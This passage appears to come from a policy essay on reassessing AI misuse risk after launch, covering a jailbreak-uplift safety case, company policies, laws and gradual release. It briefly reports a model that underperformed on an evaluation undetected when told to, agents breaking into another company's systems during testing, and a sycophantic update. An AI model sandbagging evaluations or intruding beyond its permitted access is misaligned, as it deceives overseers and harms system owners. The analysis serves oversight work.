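Here *a* is the number of attempts a year, *D* is the damage from a successful one, *p(t)* is the chance that someone who spends time *t* succeeds, and *f(t)* describes how long people are willing to spend. The integral is simply the average chance of success. Uplift is the risk with the safeguarded assistant minus the risk with no assistant. (In the printed formula for the risk with no assistant, the success curve is the one for the unprotected assistant, which looks like a misprint.)

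Safeguards lower the risk by wasting an attacker's time. If a novice needs *r* requests and makes *Q* of them a week, the work takes *r/Q* weeks with an unprotected assistant. Safeguards add *E(r)* weeks of evasion, so:

p(r/Q + E(r)) with safeguards = p(r/Q) without safeguards

Suppose, with invented numbers, that novices make 100 attempts a year to shut down a hospital's computers, and that each success does $20 million of damage. The red team finds that every week of useful work requires two more weeks of getting around safeguards, so someone who spends 12 weeks gets only four weeks of useful work.

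| Time spent | Share of attempts | Success with no assistant | Success with unprotected assistant | Success with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 70% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| 12 weeks | 25% | 1% | 10% | 2% |
| 36 weeks | 5% | 5% | 30% | 10% |
| Average chance | | 0.5% | 5.4% | 1.0% |
| Damage per year | | $10 million | $108 million | $20 million |

The uplift is $98 million a year without safeguards and $10 million with them. If the developer has set its limit at $25 million, it can launch.

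After launch, the red team keeps working and can search social media for jailbreaks or buy them on black markets, as attackers would. If the estimated risk is heading above the limit, the developer has a month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access. Clymer and colleagues chose a month arbitrarily but suggest checking it with a simulation in which novices start attempts at random times and one jailbreak suddenly defeats all the safeguards. In their example, the risk took three months to pass the limit, so a month was fast enough.

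It would not be fast enough for the hospitals. Once a jailbreak removed the extra work, people who spend only four weeks on an attempt would succeed 2% of the time, and that group alone would do $28 million of damage a year. The risk would pass the limit within about four weeks, possibly before the red team had heard of the jailbreak.

### The assumptions most likely to fail

The safety case assumes a fixed number of attempts, but a helpful assistant may lead more people to try. If attempts doubled to 200 a year, the damage with safeguards would be $40 million and the uplift $30 million, which is over the limit. The red team can't detect this increase because it measures only how hard an attack is.

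The case also assumes that people send the same requests, in the same order, that they would have sent to an unprotected assistant. But the chikungunya researchers' platform sent refused requests to another company's model. Adding that model to the "no assistant" baseline would only partly solve the problem, because two models together may help an attacker more than either could alone.

The assumption about time is now the most outdated. Clymer and colleagues assume that a novice needs at least two weeks to succeed, and they acknowledge that their method doesn't suit harms that happen much faster. With its cyber safeguards off, GPT-6.2 Astra typically took over AISI's simulated company network in less than a day. A month's grace period doesn't help against an attack that fast, so the safeguards have to work from the start, or the developer has to restrict who gets the model.

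Another premise has weakened since 2025. The case relies on the judgement that models could not fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety testing. Since then, testers have told Astra to underperform on an evaluation, and it did so without being caught. This doesn't show that Astra would underperform unprompted, but a developer could no longer reuse the premise in a new safety case without checking it.

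The numbers are also very uncertain, as Clymer and colleagues acknowledge. If the estimates of attempts and damage could each be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, the $10 million uplift could be anywhere from about $1 million to $90 million. Assuming the worst about everything would lead the developer to raise false alarms and block useful products.

The model is more reliable for tracking changes in risk than for estimating its size. If a new jailbreak makes novices five times as likely to succeed, the expected damage also rises fivefold, whatever the true number of attempts or the damage from each. A developer should therefore trust this kind of safety case more to detect rising risk after launch than to prove before launch that the risk is below $25 million.

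### What the companies have promised

Three leading developers have published policies on when they reassess their models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to regular reports on all its public models. OpenAI divides its promises between the two frameworks already mentioned. The *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers models from Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory.

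| Trigger | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| More capable model | Publishes an extra analysis if the model is significantly more capable | Assesses every frontier model, and updates with unexpectedly large gains | Assesses each new frontier model, and later versions if new abilities could undermine the earlier judgement |
| New tool or use | No separate trigger | Reassesses after significant changes, such as allowing fine-tuning | No separate trigger |
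| Incident or failed safeguard | No separate trigger for an early report | Reviews the safeguards; may update its EU report | May update its safety case |
| Elapsed time | Publishes a risk report every three to six months | Considers updating its EU reports on its most capable models every six months | Reviews the framework at least yearly |

Anthropic's fixed schedule is the strongest promise here because it doesn't depend on anyone deciding that something has changed. But a serious case of misuse could take months to appear in a risk report, although Anthropic can act sooner. OpenAI has the best list of events, but its six-month check has generous exceptions, and OpenAI can skip an update if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, even if attackers' methods have.

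All three companies collect evidence from the use of their systems, but none has stated how much of it would force a change. Anthropic uses bug bounties and threat intelligence to keep assessing jailbreaks that could help with biological and chemical weapons. OpenAI's sources include monitoring and incident investigations. Google DeepMind (2025) said it would "continue to review and update" a safety case after launch, while its current framework says only that monitoring may lead to an update. The weaker wording gives outsiders less to hold the company to, though it may make little difference in practice.

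Monitoring matters most for persuasion. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would address this risk through its terms of service and by watching how people use its released models. OpenAI still considers monitoring better than pre-launch tests for many manipulation risks, including influence operations. That makes sense for operations that depend on an audience, but a developer that relies on monitoring gets little warning if a new model is far more persuasive than the last. Google DeepMind keeps a provisional capability threshold for manipulation, which seems wiser.

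A new assessment can also lead a developer to loosen safeguards. If a rival releases an equally dangerous model with weaker protection, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, provided it says so publicly, does not meaningfully increase the overall risk and still protects its model better than the rival does. Google DeepMind also considers what other public models can do. Each decision may be reasonable by itself, but if several companies reason this way, the least careful one can lower the standard for all.

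Companies can also change the policies themselves. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally committed to pausing if it couldn't put adequate protections in place. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and no longer makes that promise unconditionally, arguing that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi objects that people had relied on the old promises when making important decisions. Both points are fair, and together they are a good argument for putting the most important duties into law.

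### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act has applied to providers of general-purpose AI models since August 2025. Providers of the most powerful models must evaluate them, reduce "systemic" risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show that they comply.

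OpenAI's six-month check comes from this code. As OpenAI interprets its duties, it must also update a model's report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the case for accepting the risk has been materially undermined. Further training, a riskier use of the model or a serious incident could each undermine that case. But *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (Raman, Shen and colleagues, 2025) criticises the code for putting serious incidents ahead of the broader, combined effects of biased answers. Other aggregate harms could be neglected in the same way, because they build up without a reportable incident on any one day.

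California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework, review it every year and explain material changes within 30 days. They must also publish a new report when they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. They generally have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, but only 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law targets catastrophes, defined as single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, and the harm from Inkwell's bank letters would be far smaller.

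New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and will give developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

The EU's Digital Services Act has the clearest rule on when a new feature requires a new assessment. Very large online platforms and search engines must assess their systemic risks at least once a year, and also before they introduce a feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The Commission is using this law to investigate whether X properly assessed Grok. The duty fits that case well, since X already had a huge audience when it added a tool for altering photographs. But it covers only very large services, so Inkwell could add a similar tool without having to assess it under this law.

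### Use inside the company

These rules would come too late if they started only at launch. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during an evaluation, before the developer had any customer use of them to monitor. A company's staff may also give a new model access to source code, computing power and the training of its successor months before the model's public release.

Anthropic promises to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed. The promise covers models that might act against their developers' intentions or automate research. The 30 days start when Anthropic makes that determination, so staff could already have been using the model for weeks. Anthropic also plans to keep logs of all its critical AI development work and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour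 by people or models.

OpenAI requires safeguards during development for a model with Critical capabilities, even if it never plans to release the model. Google DeepMind reviews high-risk internal uses for similar dangers, but requires no such review for misuse. It considers background checks and access restrictions enough for now to deal with dishonest employees. That may be right while only a few trusted people have access, but those controls offer little protection if a criminal steals an employee's login.

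California's law also covers internal use. Large developers must send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use to the state, normally every three months. The summaries are confidential, but someone outside the company learns of the risk before a launch.

### The argument over gradual release

Developers often defend releasing models in steps by arguing that they learn things from real use that they cannot learn from tests. OpenAI (2023) credited its experience with "iterative deployment" for improvements to its safety work. Its experience with GPT-3 partly supports this, although the company could have learned much of the same from a small pilot.

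Critics object that users carry the risk while the developer learns. Williams and Scurrell (2026) argue in *The Watchtower Imperative* that developers test their systems with a typical adult in mind and then release them to children, distressed teenagers and older people whose judgement is declining. A tester who works in security may recognise manipulation that a child would take for friendly conversation. Williams and Scurrell want outside experts to test systems before launch and keep monitoring them afterwards, because the developer has a commercial reason to find its own product ready.

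People who never use the product can get hurt too. Unlike someone who asks a chatbot for advice, the people who receive letters a fraudster wrote with it never chose to use it, and they gain nothing from whatever the developer learns.

Much of this dispute depends on how gradual the release is. Suppose a new model seriously harms one user in 10,000. If the developer gives it to 30,000 people and watches them carefully, about three will be seriously harmed, and the developer has a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. If the developer gives it to 300 million people before looking, about 30,000 will be seriously harmed. The developer would learn more about rarer problems from the larger release, but it is hard to justify when a much smaller one would very likely have revealed this problem.

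A small release helps only if the developer looks for the right thing and waits long enough. When OpenAI A/B tested the sycophantic GPT-4o update, it measured popularity when it should have looked for distress. Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview is a better example of a gradual release, though its carefully chosen partners could reveal little about what criminals would try.

The defenders are right that no test can replace real use, but this justifies only a small release with a clear rule for stopping it, not skipping a test that takes little time or money. It is also a poor argument for releasing a model that could cause a catastrophe the first time somebody misuses it.

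### How far the comparison with medicines goes

Williams and Scurrell consider drug safety monitoring the closest precedent for tracking harms that build up over a person's life. Trials of a new drug typically start with a few dozen volunteers, then expand to hundreds of patients and then to as many as a few thousand. After approval, companies and regulators keep looking for side effects that the trials were too small or too short to reveal.

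The comparison with drug trials supports gradual release, but developers who use it should also accept the other safeguards in drug testing and approval. Trial participants know they are in an experiment, and researchers agree in advance when to stop. A regulator decides whether the drug goes on sale, whereas most AI developers decide for themselves whether to release their models. Williams and Scurrell report that even in medicine, only 9% of AI tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration have a plan for monitoring after launch.

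Drugs are also easier to monitor than AI models. A pill sold in March is chemically the same as one sold in September, so doctors can combine reports from both months. A developer may update its model several times in that period, and each update makes the older reports less useful. Unlike a drug manufacturer, the developer of an open-weight model also cannot recall the copies it has released.

Most importantly, attackers deliberately look for ways around a safeguard, and drug side effects involve no such adversary. Antibiotics are a better comparison for misuse, because bacteria evolve resistance and doctors have to keep checking whether an old treatment still works. But attackers can adapt faster than bacteria, since they can read about a new jailbreak on a forum and try it that evening. A review schedule that is good enough for drug side effects may therefore be much too slow for a broken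 safeguard.
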